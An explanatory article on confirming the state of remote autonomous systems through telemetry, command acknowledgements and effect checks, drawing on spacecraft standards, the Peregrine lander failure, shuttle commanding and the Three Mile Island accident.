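# Confirming the state of remote autonomous systems through telemetry and independent checks

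## What does it mean to verify a remote system instead of trusting a report?

Verifying a remote system means working out its state from measurements and independent checks, without relying on the word of whoever did the work. People who run spacecraft, reactors, railways and driverless vehicles from a distance face this problem because they cannot walk up to the equipment and inspect it. Most of what they know comes from telemetry, the measurements and status data that the system automatically sends to its supervisors.

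Suppose a controller on Earth wants to close a valve between a bottle of high-pressure helium and a propellant tank on an uncrewed spacecraft. The controller sends the instruction by radio, onboard software decodes it and drives the valve, a seal presses against its seat, and the helium stops flowing. A message then comes back that the work is done. This message is a completion report from the executing party, meaning whoever or whatever carried out the instruction. The valve's commanded state is now "closed", but this can differ from its actual state, which is where the seal physically sits.

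The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards through ECSS, which builds this distinction into its standard for operating uncrewed spacecraft (ECSS, 2025). The standard requires telemetry to let ground controllers determine the spacecraft's status and health without relying on knowledge of previous commands, onboard actions or telemetry. A controller who had lost the entire command log should still be able to find out whether the valve is closed.

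Verification has a limit because telemetry is also a report, and the sensors and software that produce it can be wrong. A controller checking a remote valve still cannot see it directly, but can rely on several reports instead of one, chosen so that they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

### From the command to its effect

"The valve is closed" combines four claims that each need their own evidence: the spacecraft received the command, accepted it, and carried it out, and the command had its intended effect.

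The ground's record of a command shows only that someone sent it. Evidence that it arrived has to come from the spacecraft. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a guide to a hazard analysis method, lists several ways a correct command can have no effect: the equipment never receives it, receives it but ignores it, or tries to carry it out but the actuator (the part that produces motion) fails.

Acceptance means that onboard software has checked the message and found it valid. Under the ECSS standard, the software must reject a command with the wrong length, a failed checksum or an invalid address. Acceptance shows only that the message was well formed, so a controller who meant valve 2 but typed valve 3 will still see the command accepted.

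Evidence that the spacecraft carried out the command varies in strength. A software record of the drive signal sent to the valve is little more than a copy of the commanded state, made closer to the valve. A switch that the valve's stem presses at the end of its travel provides stronger evidence. Engineers call this a direct indication because the component's physical position drives the signal. ECSS asks for status information from direct measurements and considers this particularly essential for onboard switches. The switch shows that the stem moved, but the pipe may still not be sealed.

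To verify that a command worked, the controller needs an effect check, which measures the change the command should have caused. If the valve has shut, pressure should stop rising in the propellant tank and stop falling in the helium bottle.

Astrobotic's *Peregrine* (2024), a post-mission report, describes how the company's uncrewed lander lost its chance to land on the Moon because a valve that had apparently closed was still leaking. On January 8, 2024, soon after the lander separated from its rocket, a preprogrammed sequence opened and closed two helium valves in turn. The first behaved normally. The second, PCV2, fed the oxidizer tanks, and after it had apparently closed, pressure in those tanks kept climbing while pressure in the helium tank fell. Less than 90 seconds later, the oxidizer tank sensors had reached the highest value they could read, but the rest of the sequence still ran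 to completion. The lander later began to tumble, and the team concluded that an oxidizer tank had probably burst. An operator cycled the valve three times to try to reseat it, but the helium pressure kept falling because the valve leaked even when closed. In ground tests after the mission, a spare valve put through similar vibration and pressure cycles leaked at roughly the same rate, and engineers who took it apart found a loosened joint and a damaged seal.

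The command came from software already on board, so it did not depend on radio reception. As far as anyone could tell, the valve had also moved as commanded. Only the pressure readings showed that the command had not achieved its purpose.

The inference is not safe in the other direction either. Helium can stop flowing because a different valve has shut or because the bottle is empty. And under the ECSS rules, if a command asks for something that is already the case, the spacecraft must still acknowledge it positively. This is a sensible rule, but it means that a success message for "close valve" is compatible with a valve that had been closed for a week. (The next section covers these formal acknowledgement messages.)

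Verification should also specify when an intended effect must occur. In October 2016, the team flying NASA's Juno spacecraft around Jupiter pressurized its propulsion system to prepare for an engine burn. JPL's *Mission Prepares for Next Jupiter Pass* (2016) reported that two helium check valves took several minutes to open instead of a few seconds. A single reading an hour later would probably have shown nothing wrong. Managers postponed the burn to study the problem, and the following February the team decided to leave Juno in its 53-day orbit instead of moving it to the planned 14-day one, as Science News' *Juno spacecraft won’t go into shorter orbit around Jupiter* reported.

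### How telemetry works

Telemetry reaches a controller through a chain of equipment. According to an outline from IEEE, the engineering society, sensors produce electrical signals, and a data system digitizes them, applies calibration, arranges the results into frames or packets and passes them to a transmitter. Software on the ground then checks the values and displays them. Every stage adds some delay and a chance of error.

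A pressure sensor converts pressure into a voltage. It responds with a slight lag, may drift as it ages, and cannot read above a maximum. On Peregrine, the oxidizer tank sensors reached their maximum and their readings stayed steady, as they would have if the valve between the helium and oxidizer tanks had closed properly. A different sensor measured falling pressure in the helium tank, which showed that helium was still flowing through the valve.

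The electronics sample that voltage at intervals, so they can miss anything that happens between two samples. For instance, the current that fires a small explosive device may start and stop before the next sample. For such fast events, ECSS requires the spacecraft to store the value and send it afterwards.

Encoding turns each sample into a number of limited precision. Suppose the system uses eight bits, which allow 256 levels, to cover a range of 0 to 400 bar. Neighboring levels are then about 1.6 bar apart, so a leak of 0.1 bar per hour could continue for almost 16 hours before the number changed. Calibration converts the number back into a pressure, so an incorrect calibration figure gives an incorrect pressure even when the sensor works correctly.

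Onboard software groups the numbers into packets, which wait for space on the link or for the next contact with a ground station. The signal then takes time to travel, and noise can corrupt or destroy packets on the way. ECSS requires each reading to make sense alone and rules out sending only the changes in a value, because one lost packet could then make every later reading wrong. Operators on the ground must also be able to recover the time at which the spacecraft sampled any status value. They can't use the arrival time instead, because a packet may have spent hours in storage.

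The next step is automatic checking, both on board and on the ground. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2024), the public draft that preceded the current standard, mentions checking a value against limits, comparing it with an expected value and checking how much it has changed. Wide limits miss slow faults, but narrowing them produces false alarms. To reduce false alarms, the current standard forbids onboard fault protection from acting on a single sample of a value, which delays its response. For example, software that waits for three consecutive bad readings taken 10 seconds apart reacts 20 seconds later than it would if it acted on the first.

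Finally, a display shows the value as a number, a color or a word such as CLOSED. It may refresh only every second or so, and if new values stop arriving, it may keep showing the last one. Old values that appear current are called stale data.

Some of what comes down this chain is reports rather than measurements. JPL's *Flight Software Case Study Spacecraft Telemetry* divides telemetry into event reports, engineering and housekeeping data, and data products. An event report such as "valve closing sequence complete" is the software's own record of what it did. It arrives by the same radio link as the pressure readings and may appear on the same screen, but it needs checking like any other completion report.

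### How old is the value on the screen?

Suppose the spacecraft samples the valve's position every 10 seconds and each reading takes 5 seconds to reach the controller's screen. A reading taken at 12:00:00 appears at 12:00:05 and stays on the screen until 12:00:15, when the reading taken at 12:00:10 replaces it. The displayed value is therefore between 5 and 15 seconds old, and 10 seconds old on average if the controller looks at a random moment.

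The greatest age of a displayed value is the sampling interval plus the delay, here 10 + 5 = 15 seconds. If one packet is lost, the old value stays on display for another interval and reaches 25 seconds. Any time spent in storage or processing adds to these ages.

The controller can use the same arithmetic to work out when to look for a result. If the command also takes 5 seconds to travel up and the valve closes at once, the spacecraft takes its next sample within the following 10 seconds, and that reading takes another 5 seconds to come down. The first reading that could reflect the command therefore arrives between 10 and 20 seconds after the controller sends the command. If the display still shows "open" at 15 seconds, the command may have worked, because the display may be showing a reading from before the valve closed. A "closed" reading that arrives at 8 seconds is not evidence of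 success, because the spacecraft took it before the command arrived.

### Who carries out the instruction

The executing party may be a human crew, onboard software or an AI agent. On a space station, an astronaut might close the valve by hand. On Peregrine, software worked through a fixed list of commands. The term "AI agent" now usually means a language model that can use tools to send commands and read the results, choosing its next step as it goes.

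A report can be misleading without any deception. An astronaut may close the wrong one of two identical valves and correctly report having closed a valve. Someone may misread a label, or correctly read a label that is wrong. Software can make a similar mistake if a configuration table assigns the valve's name to the wrong output.

Assumed results are probably harder to notice. The astronaut turns the handle until it stops and reports that the flow has stopped, though nobody has looked at a pressure gauge. Software does much the same when it sends a closing signal and then records "closed". A report may also rest on an old reading. ECSS warns about values left over from equipment that is now switched off, and it requires onboard autonomous processes to use only valid readings. The 2024 draft gives the example of a gyroscope, whose output is random when the power is off, so anyone interpreting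 it also needs the power status.

Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verifying an AI agent's work requires comparing the observed state of the environment with the objective the agent received, and that asking the same model whether it believes it succeeded is not enough. Reviewing published research and technical specifications, they find that the evidence that agents can now act through more kinds of interface is stronger than the evidence that anyone can independently verify the results. They present this as a judgment about representative sources, not a measured trend. They also point out that a narrow coding agent, whose work leaves test results and a record of every changed line, may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account through a screen. A better model therefore does not automatically leave better evidence.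 A later section covers how accurate agents' reports have been in practice.

The supervisor is exposed to some of the same errors as the executing party. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) lists inaccurate measurements, delayed feedback and missing or incorrect information among the things that can go wrong in a control loop, and these affect anyone who relies on the feedback. If the onboard software and the controller both rely on the same position switch to report "closed", they will agree whether or not the switch is right. ECSS therefore requires that at least two independently obtained measurements show the state of every mission-critical function.

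### What greater autonomy changes

So far the controller has specified which valve to operate. When the spacecraft has more autonomy, the controller may instead ask for a result, such as "keep the oxidizer tank within its pressure limits", and let the spacecraft choose the valves and timing. ECSS distinguishes four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission: real-time control from the ground, execution of operations planned in advance, adaptive operations that respond to events, and goal-oriented operations in which the spacecraft replans for itself.

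In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) propose a finer scale modeled on the levels for driverless cars. They intend it mainly for teaching and for communicating with lawmakers and the public, so it describes capabilities and does not measure how well supervision works at each level.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic controllability | Switches to a protective safe mode when it detects an anomaly | Analyzes the situation and commands every other action |
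| 1. Ground systems assistance | Sends its own analysis of its situation | Commands every action; can use other telemetry to confirm the analysis |
| 2. Advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Decides whether to act on them |
| 3. Partial automation | Deals with faults and risks without approval; proposes mission plans | Approves mission plans and monitors actions |
| 4. Full automation | Makes and executes mission plans; reports actions and results | Monitors on a regular schedule |
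| 5. Autonomous | Sets its own mission parameters and plans; reports on request | Monitors occasionally |

Baker and Phillips observe that the language between ground and spacecraft shifts from detailed commands and nearly raw telemetry to tasks and goals, and eventually to strategy. This leaves fewer individual commands to confirm, which is much of the attraction when contact is brief or slow. But it also leaves the controller with fewer commanded states to compare telemetry against. If nobody on the ground asked for PCV2 to be closed, the ground has no commanded state for PCV2, and the log of what the spacecraft decided to do comes from the spacecraft.

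The ECSS standard requires the spacecraft to remain observable even when the ground sends few commands. Onboard autonomy must report every operationally significant action, and the ground must have access to any value an autonomous function uses, including inputs and outputs. A single command may start an automated process that pursues a goal, but only if the process has a bounded duration and the ground can monitor it through telemetry.

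Confirming that a goal was met also requires checking more than the quantity it names. If the oxidizer tank stays within its pressure limits all day, the spacecraft may have managed the helium valves well, or it may have let helium leak in and vented the excess overboard along with some oxidizer. The tank pressure could look the same in both cases, so the controller would need the helium pressure, the remaining oxidizer and the record of valve movements to tell which happened.

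## How does an operator confirm that a command took effect?

Operators confirm that a command took effect through acknowledgements and effect checks, which use measurements from the equipment to look for the expected change. Acknowledgements are messages showing that the spacecraft received, accepted, started or completed a particular command, but they usually come from the same software that carried it out. Most control systems try to collect both, because measurements from the equipment don't identify which command caused a change.

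### The shuttle's single-stage and two-stage commands

*Commanding 1102* (Brown, Merritt and Dell'Osso, 1988), a training workbook for mission controllers, describes one procedure for NASA space shuttle commands that took effect immediately and another for commands that controllers inspected first. Astronauts could operate the shuttle's systems from keyboards and switch panels, but ground controllers sent most commands to reduce the crew's workload. A typical command traveled from Mission Control to a ground station at White Sands, New Mexico, and then through a relay satellite to the shuttle, where an onboard computer validated it and passed it to the right equipment.

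The shuttle executed a single-stage command as soon as the computer validated it, and sent back no message about it. The only confirmation was telemetry showing the result, such as a transmitter being on after a controller had commanded it on. Controllers called this telemetry the end-item response because it came from the equipment at the end of the chain.

With a two-stage command, the computer first stored the command in a buffer (a temporary holding area) and sent the stored copy back to Mission Control. A program or a person there compared the copy with the original. If the two matched, Mission Control sent a second command to execute the buffer's contents. The controller then looked for the end-item response, just as for a single-stage command.

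Many of the two-stage commands listed by Brown and colleagues loaded data into the shuttle's computers, such as its position and velocity, guidance targets for leaving orbit, and gyroscope corrections. These commands probably had two stages because errors in such data can stay hidden. A controller who turns off the wrong transmitter will probably find out within seconds, but a wrong guidance target might have no visible effect until the shuttle fires its engines hours later.

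### What a read-back can and cannot catch

In a read-back, the spacecraft returns a command waiting on board for comparison with the one Mission Control sent. This catches bits changed by radio noise, missing parts of a long data load, and data the computer stored incorrectly. Even a one-bit error could matter. In Shuttle commands that switched equipment, one of the command word's 48 bits determined whether the command set or reset the output.

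A read-back cannot catch an error made before transmission. If an engineer calculates the wrong guidance target or a controller selects the wrong command, the buffer will hold the same error and the two copies will match. Catching these errors takes another check, such as having a colleague calculate the target separately.

A read-back also cannot catch anything that goes wrong after it. In the workbook's list of codes, the command that executes the buffer is single-stage, so nobody compares a copy of it before it acts. The computer might then send the stored command to the wrong place, or a relay might stick. Controllers therefore needed the end-item response even when the read-back matched the command perfectly.

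Noise sometimes corrupts the read-back on its way down even though the stored command is correct, so an operator can't tell from a single mismatch which one is wrong. But the shuttle has not yet executed anything, so the mistake does little harm, and the workbook lists commands for clearing the buffer or correcting it word by word.

The larger drawback of two-stage commands is delay. If a signal takes 5 seconds each way, the result of a single-stage command can reach the ground 10 seconds after the controller sends it. A two-stage command needs two round trips, so its result takes at least 20 seconds. The extra round trip is tolerable in Earth orbit, but much less so when a signal takes minutes or hours to arrive.

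The European ECSS operability standard requires a read-back for mission-critical data that a controller loads into a hardware register, a small store that equipment reads directly. Telemetry must report the exact value now in the register, and a separate execute command is required so that the controller can verify the data first. The standard also requires at least two command actions for any mission-critical function, such as one command to arm an explosive device and another to fire it. Arming protects against a single stray command but doesn't involve a comparison, so a controller who arms and fires the wrong device gets no warning.

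### Three methods in ESA's control software

A controller can check a few commands by eye, but a busy mission needs software for this. In *Advanced Telecommand Verification*, Armitage and Kalicharan describe how the European Space Agency's SCOS-2000 control software verifies commands. Both work for Terma, which develops its own control software, so they have a commercial interest in the limitations they identify. Still, their account is specific about how the methods work and where they fail.

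The SCOS-2000 control software has a database that specifies what should confirm each command and when. Global settings add the signal's travel time and an allowance for irregular timing. The software can use an expected telemetry value, a report packet about the command, or an alarm for changes that no command explains.

The most general method is to compare telemetry with the value expected after the command. If a controller commands a valve closed, the database might require the valve's status to read CLOSED within a certain time. The software waits for a time window to open, takes the first sample after that, and compares it with the expected value. This works on any spacecraft that sends telemetry, even if it doesn't send acknowledgements.

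A telemetry sample showing that a valve is closed does not refer to the command, so it can't confirm that the command closed the valve. Onboard fault protection may have closed it a moment earlier, or it may have been closed all along. Controllers can rule out the second possibility by checking the telemetry before they send the command, but the first is harder to exclude.

The spacecraft can also send a short packet that identifies the command and the stage it has reached. An unrelated change on board cannot produce one, so the packet links the confirmation to the command much more clearly than a change in telemetry does.

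The link can be ambiguous because part of the command's identity is a number from a counter that eventually returns to zero. If the counter has only 256 values, commands 10 and 266 carry the same number. If command 10 is still waiting in an onboard schedule when the controller sends command 266, a report about one could be mistaken for a report about the other. Armitage and Kalicharan write that this ambiguity occurred on a major science mission that had a reduced counter range and many stored commands.

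Report packets also use downlink capacity, and they work only if the spacecraft and the ground share a protocol. A more basic limitation is that onboard software writes them, so a packet can report that a command was completed when it wasn't.

SCOS-2000 can also treat any change in a value as an error unless someone has sent a command that would cause it. Other systems call this check "change on command only". After a controller sends the command, the value can change within a time window without raising an alarm. Any later change raises an alarm until a controller sends the command again.

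Alarms for uncommanded changes can reveal problems that the other methods miss. If a valve opens by itself, there is no command to confirm, so the verification software's other checks don't monitor it. If a controller sends a command to close valve 2 but valve 3 moves, the alarm for valve 3 shows which valve the command reached.

However, the alarm will not go off if a command does nothing, because it allows the value to change after a command but does not require it to. It also works only for values that should stay constant between commands. If onboard software operates the valve many times a day, most of the alarms will be false.

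### Combining the methods and setting the time windows

For an important command, a controller would want both a report packet and a telemetry value to confirm completion. SCOS-2000 does not allow this, because each stage of a command can have only one type of verification. Completion is the stage where it is most important to check an acknowledgement against a measurement, although Armitage and Kalicharan call the limitation minor because it matters only at that stage.

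Several missions have worked around this limitation by checking the telemetry value in the last of the software's stages for reporting progress partway through a command. This leaves the completion stage for the report packet, so both checks run on the same command. However, a stage labeled "progress" then contains evidence about the final result, which may confuse anyone unfamiliar with the arrangement. Armitage and Kalicharan suggest that a separate final stage would have been better.

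A later command can also prevent confirmation of an earlier one. If a controller switches a heater on and then off again before the first confirmation arrives, telemetry may never show the heater on. Reporting the first command as failed would be misleading, so SCOS-2000 marks its verification as "superseded".

Many commands may be awaiting confirmation at once. Armitage and Kalicharan give the example of a system that sends 100 commands a second, with a verification time-out of 30 seconds and a signal delay of 10 seconds. The software must keep track of (30 + 10) × 100 = 4,000 commands. Even this list takes up only megabytes of memory, but no person could follow it without software that picks out the exceptions.

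Scheduled commands complicate the timing further. A controller may send a command today for the spacecraft to execute tomorrow, and SCOS-2000 moves the time window to match. If the schedule on board is later changed to delay a group of commands by an hour, but the ground software does not follow the change, the software will check for the results an hour early and report failures that never happened. According to Armitage and Kalicharan, handling such changes is complex and differs between missions, partly because, as far as they know, no ESA mission has followed the packet standard exactly.

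Terma's software addresses this with short scripts that mission staff can edit. A script detects commands that alter the onboard schedule and shifts the corresponding time windows. If the spacecraft repeats a command by itself, for instance whenever it reaches a certain point in its orbit, a script can track the orbital position in telemetry and reopen the window each time the command should run.

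The same approach could also work for commands that onboard software issues in response to events, provided operators have a good enough model of that software. The model only predicts that the spacecraft has issued a command, so telemetry still has to confirm it. If the model is wrong, the window will open at the wrong time.

### What the European acknowledgement reports mean

SCOS-2000 checks for report packets that follow ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016), the European standard for the contents of command and telemetry packets. The standard defines reports for four stages of a command.

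| Stage | What a success report shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The command passed the spacecraft's initial checks, for example for corruption and for whether the service that executes it is available | Whether it was the right command, and whether it will start |
| Start | The conditions for beginning execution were met | Whether any equipment has responded |
| Progress | The conditions for a particular step were met | Whether later steps will succeed |
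| Completion | No step failed, and any conditions defined for the end of the command were met | Anything those conditions do not cover |

Each stage has a failure report with a code for the reason. A separate report covers commands that fail aboard the spacecraft before they reach the software that should execute them.

A report of successful completion means only that the software checked the conditions the designers defined for that command. According to a note in the standard, it does not necessarily mean that execution succeeded. If the designers defined no conditions, the software has nothing to check at the end.

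To carry out a simple on/off command, such as switching on a device or opening a valve, the software sends a signal to the device's hardware address. The standard describes such direct device commands as a way to bypass normal onboard functions, with minimal onboard verification. A success report for one of these commands may therefore mean little more than that the software sent the signal. The valve light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misled operators in a similar way in 1979, as the next section explains.

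A missing report can mean that the command worked and nobody requested a report, that the command never arrived, or that the report was lost on the way down. Each command contains four flags that the sender uses to request success reports at acceptance, start, progress and completion. To save downlink capacity, the spacecraft sends only the success reports requested, but it reports failures regardless. A controller may therefore mistake silence for success when a command is lost on the way up, because no software on board has received the command and can report its failure.

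For an important command, the controller should request success reports and treat the command as "unconfirmed" if one is missing. The ECSS operability standard makes it safer to resend the command by requiring that repetition never permanently damage or disable anything on board. The standard also rules out commands that alternate between two actions. If a single "heater switch" command turned the heater on the first time and off the second, a controller who resent it after losing an acknowledgement would turn the heater back off.

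That standard calls for controllers to verify commands with both report packets and housekeeping telemetry, the routine measurements that a spacecraft sends at regular intervals, rather than with reports alone. It also requires the effect of a command to be visible in telemetry whenever the command can succeed. This matters most for commands that change the telemetry system itself. For example, switching off the unit that produces ordinary telemetry would also remove the evidence that the command worked. The effect therefore has to appear in a separate, high-priority stream, which hardware typically generates without relying on the main onboard software.

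### What the revised packet standard changes

ECSS has drafted a revision of the packet standard but had not published it by July 2026, when its *Space engineering* page still listed the April 2016 version as active. ECSS put the draft out for public review from December 12, 2024, to February 28, 2025 (ECSS, 2024). In October 2025, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, a talk by European Space Agency staff, still described the revision as an "upcoming update" (Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo, 2025).

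The 2024 draft of ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* keeps the same four stages and adds counters, which the 2016 version does not define. Onboard software would count the commands that passed or failed routing, acceptance, start and completion.

Counters would help a controller notice when a command is lost without any report. Suppose a controller sends 40 commands to one onboard process without asking for acceptance reports. If the process's count of accepted commands rises by 39 and its count of rejected ones stays the same, one command was lost before the process could accept or reject it. The controller would still have to work out which one.

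The draft also states that a command aborted partway through must produce a report of failed completion. It keeps the warning about successful completion, so controllers would still need to measure the command's effect.

### A worked example: switching on a heater

Suppose a controller wants to warm a spacecraft's battery, which has been steady at 2°C. The heater draws 2 amperes from a 28-volt supply, so it produces 56 watts. Signals take 5 seconds each way, and the spacecraft samples its telemetry every 10 seconds. The onboard software needs up to 1 second to close the heater's relay, an electrically operated switch. The controller allows another second for small variations in timing.

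Before sending the command, the controller checks that the relay reads OFF, the heater current is zero and the battery is at 2°C. Without these readings, a later "relay ON" would be weak evidence that the command worked, because the spacecraft must acknowledge a command to switch on the heater even if the heater is already on. ECSS requires that the readings showing whether a unit is safe to switch on be available independently of that unit, so the battery temperature should be readable while the heater is off.

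The command reaches the spacecraft after 5 seconds, and the relay closes by 6 seconds. The acceptance report arrives on the ground at about 10 seconds and the completion report at about 11. The controller then knows that the software accepted the command and reported it complete. For a simple on/off command, "complete" may mean only that the software sent the signal to the relay.

The next evidence is the heater current. The time window for it should open when any new reading must have been taken after the relay closed:

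5 seconds up + 1 second to execute + 5 seconds down + 1 second of margin = 12 seconds

Since readings come every 10 seconds, the next one should arrive by about 22 seconds. If the verification window closed then, a single lost packet would look like a failed command, so the controller might extend it to 32 seconds. SCOS-2000 checks the first sample after the window opens. If the window opens too early, that sample may be from before the relay closed, and SCOS-2000 would report a working heater as a failure.

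A reading close to 2 amperes shows that electricity is flowing through the heater circuit. This is better evidence than the relay's status, because the relay can be closed while the wire beyond it is broken. The controller can also look for a 2-ampere rise in the spacecraft's total current, which a different sensor measures.

The temperature takes longer to respond. If the battery weighs 10 kilograms and each kilogram takes about 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, then 56 watts will warm it by 56 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0056°C per second, or about a third of a degree per minute. With a sensor that reads in steps of 0.5°C, up to 90 seconds could pass before the reading changes. After 10 minutes, the battery should be roughly 3°C warmer, slightly less than calculated because a warmer battery loses more heat. A temperature check therefore needs its own window, several minutes after the one for current.

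If the evidence disagrees, the pattern helps to locate the problem:

| What the controller sees | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| No acknowledgement and no current | The command never arrived, or the link has failed in both directions |
| No acknowledgement, but a current of 2 amperes | The acknowledgement was lost, or something else switched the heater on |
| Completion report, but the relay still reads OFF | The relay did not close, its status sensor is wrong, or the signal went to a different device |
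| Relay reads ON, but there is no current | The heater circuit is broken, or a thermostat is holding it open |
| Current of 2 amperes, but no warming after 10 minutes | The heater has come loose from the battery, the current is flowing through a different heater, or the temperature sensor is stuck |
| Battery warms, but there is no current | The heat comes from elsewhere, such as sunlight or the battery's own operation, or the current sensor has failed |

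When a heater has a thermostat, the command only permits the heater to run, so zero current doesn't necessarily mean the command failed. If the thermostat switches on below 0°C and the battery is at 2°C, zero current is the correct result. A controller who expects 2 amperes will record a failure and may start replacing a healthy heater with its backup. An alarm for uncommanded changes in current would also sound every time the thermostat switched, so the controller should apply the alarm to the relay instead.

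It also helps to change one thing at a time. ECSS, for example, forbids a single command that both starts trickle-charging a battery and switches on a heater, unless the two operations always belong together. If both started at once, the controller would find it harder to tell from the current and temperature which had worked.

### When an astronaut carries out the step

On the International Space Station, controllers can check the effect of an astronaut's work the same way they check the effect of a remote command, provided the equipment has sensors. A heater draws the same 2 amperes whether an astronaut switches it on by hand or a controller does so by radio. Astronauts follow a written procedure and report progress by radio, so a spoken "heater on" replaces the acceptance and completion reports that acknowledge a remote command. The controller can compare the spoken report with telemetry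 before the crew moves to the next step.

A controller gets a more useful answer by asking an astronaut "What does the gauge read?" than by asking "Is the valve closed?" The astronaut might say yes to the second question just because both of them expect the valve to be closed. Answering the first requires someone to look at the gauge, and gives the controller a number to compare with telemetry. This works best if the controller has not already mentioned the expected value.

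Many manual steps have no sensor, so telemetry may not show whether an astronaut has fully tightened a bolt, connected the right hose or seated a filter properly. Controllers then have to rely on what the crew can read aloud, film, photograph or test.

A spoken read-back works much like the shuttle's buffer. The astronaut repeats the instruction before acting, and the controller compares it with the original. This catches a misheard number, but it cannot catch a mistake in the procedure or prevent the astronaut from then reaching for the neighboring valve. Reading out the label on the valve is a stronger check because the information comes from the hardware, not the instruction.

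Live video lets the controller see which valve the astronaut touches, in time to stop a mistake. It needs a working video link and a clear camera angle, and it rarely shows how tight something is. Photographs can show finer detail, and specialists can study them later. But each shows only one moment. A close-up may also show that a connector is properly seated without showing whether it is the right connector, so the picture should include the label and enough of the surroundings to identify the part.

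The crew and controllers need a test with a measurable result to confirm that a wire conducts or that a seal holds, because pictures can't show either. After an astronaut connects a cable, controllers can power the equipment behind it and look for current and data. After an astronaut connects a hose or closes a hatch, they can pressurize the space behind the seal and see whether the pressure holds.

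A pressure test can only show that any leak is smaller than a certain size. Suppose a gauge reads in steps of 1 millimeter of mercury (normal air pressure is 760). If the reading does not change for 10 minutes, the space is losing less than about 6 millimeters per hour. If it does not change for 30 minutes, the limit falls to about 2 millimeters per hour. The acceptable leak rate therefore determines how long the test must last.

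A drop in temperature can look like a leak. In a sealed space, air pressure is proportional to absolute temperature, so at 20°C (293 kelvin), cooling by one degree lowers the pressure by 1/293, or about 2.6 millimeters of mercury. Over half an hour, this would look like a leak of more than 5 millimeters per hour. Warming can hide a real leak. Controllers can correct for both effects if they also measure the air temperature. Otherwise they can extend the test, since the pressure levels off once the air stops cooling but keeps falling if there is a leak.

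Air from the cabin can also hide a leak. When a visiting spacecraft docks with the station, a small space remains between the two hatches. If air escapes from this space to the outside while cabin air leaks in through the station's hatch, the pressure there may stay nearly steady. Starting the test at cabin pressure reduces the problem because at first there is no pressure difference to push air through the hatch.

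## Why can a display show a state that does not exist?

A display labeled with the name of a valve or a speed limit may actually show an electrical signal, a step in a program or a value stored before a fault. This input usually matches the actual state of the valve or speed limit, so operators have little reason to think about the difference until the two disagree.

They disagreed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, on Japan's Hayabusa asteroid probe in 2005 and on a railway in Wales in 2017. In each case, people had a positive indication that an important step had worked when it had not. The lamps and screens themselves were in working order, and nobody had lied. (Failed sensors are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

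### The light at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps circulated water past the hot core at a pressure high enough to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept that pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top opened and let steam out through a pipe to a drain tank. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could shut off that pipe with a second valve, called the block valve.

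At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened within seconds. The reactor then shut down automatically and the pressure fell. About 13 seconds into the accident, the control system cut the power holding the relief valve open, but the valve stuck open instead of closing.

The relief-valve light in the control room was wired to the circuit that operated the valve, so it went out when the circuit lost power, whether or not the valve had closed. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was still open. Coolant escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes before a supervisor who had just arrived had the block valve closed. About half of the core eventually melted.

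Emergency pumps had started automatically in the first few minutes, but the operators cut back their flow because the pressurizer seemed to be filling up. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), in *The Need for Change*, agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It found that the operators' training had not prepared them for such confusing circumstances, and that the written procedures could be read as calling for the actions they took.

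The operators also had other evidence of a leak:

| Indication | What it showed | Why operators discounted it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in the pipe leading from the relief valve | As high as 285°F (141°C), when a plant procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve | A slight leak had kept the pipe hot before the accident, and the valve had just opened, which would heat the pipe anyway |
| Pressure and temperature in the drain tank | A rise, until the tank's safety disk burst after about 15 minutes | The gauges were on a panel behind the main one, out of the operators' sight |
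| Water in the containment building's sump, and the building's pressure and temperature | All rising | The operators did not connect them with the relief valve, and a leak of steam elsewhere could have similar effects |
| Reactor coolant pressure | Low | The water level in the pressurizer was high, which operators had learned to treat as a sign that the system was full |
| Vibration of the coolant pumps | Increasing, because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water | The operators treated it as a danger to the pumps and switched them off |

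Each of these readings had an innocent explanation, and operators also had more than 100 alarms to attend to. The pipe temperature had lost much of its value as a warning before the accident began, because heat in a pipe that is always hot is weak evidence of a change. A second reading later would still have helped, because leftover heat fades while a pipe carrying steam stays hot.

The pressurizer level was probably the most damaging indication because its reading was accurate. As pressure fell, water boiled elsewhere in the reactor system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose while the total amount of water fell. The operators were using the level in this one tank to judge how much water was in the whole system.

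Denton (1980), who directed reactor regulation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), released part of a draft of the Rogovin report, the agency's special inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. According to the draft, the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had written to the managers of its other plants after an instrument failure in California in 1978. It told them that pressurizer level and coolant pressure together gave assurance that the system was full. When a relief valve is stuck open, the level reads high but the pressure reads low, so the two readings together give no such assurance. An operator who remembers only the part about level will wrongly conclude that the system is full.

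### The same valve fault at Davis-Besse and Beznau

Relief valves had stuck open at other plants, and the operators there had found the problem much sooner. One stuck open on September 24, 1977, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, also a Babcock & Wilcox plant. *A Little Background*, Devanney's blog post on the history of nuclear power, describes how the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, found the problem. About 10 minutes in, Derivan realized that boiling in the core could be pushing the pressurizer level up, but he did not know why the water was boiling. About 23 minutes in, he heard that pressure was rising in the containment building. Steam had to be escaping into the building, so he ordered the block valve closed.

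Derivan diagnosed the leak from its effect, rising containment pressure. Three Mile Island's operators also had that reading, so it does not explain the difference. The operators at Davis-Besse also had more time, because their reactor was running at only about 9 percent of full power and had less heat to remove.

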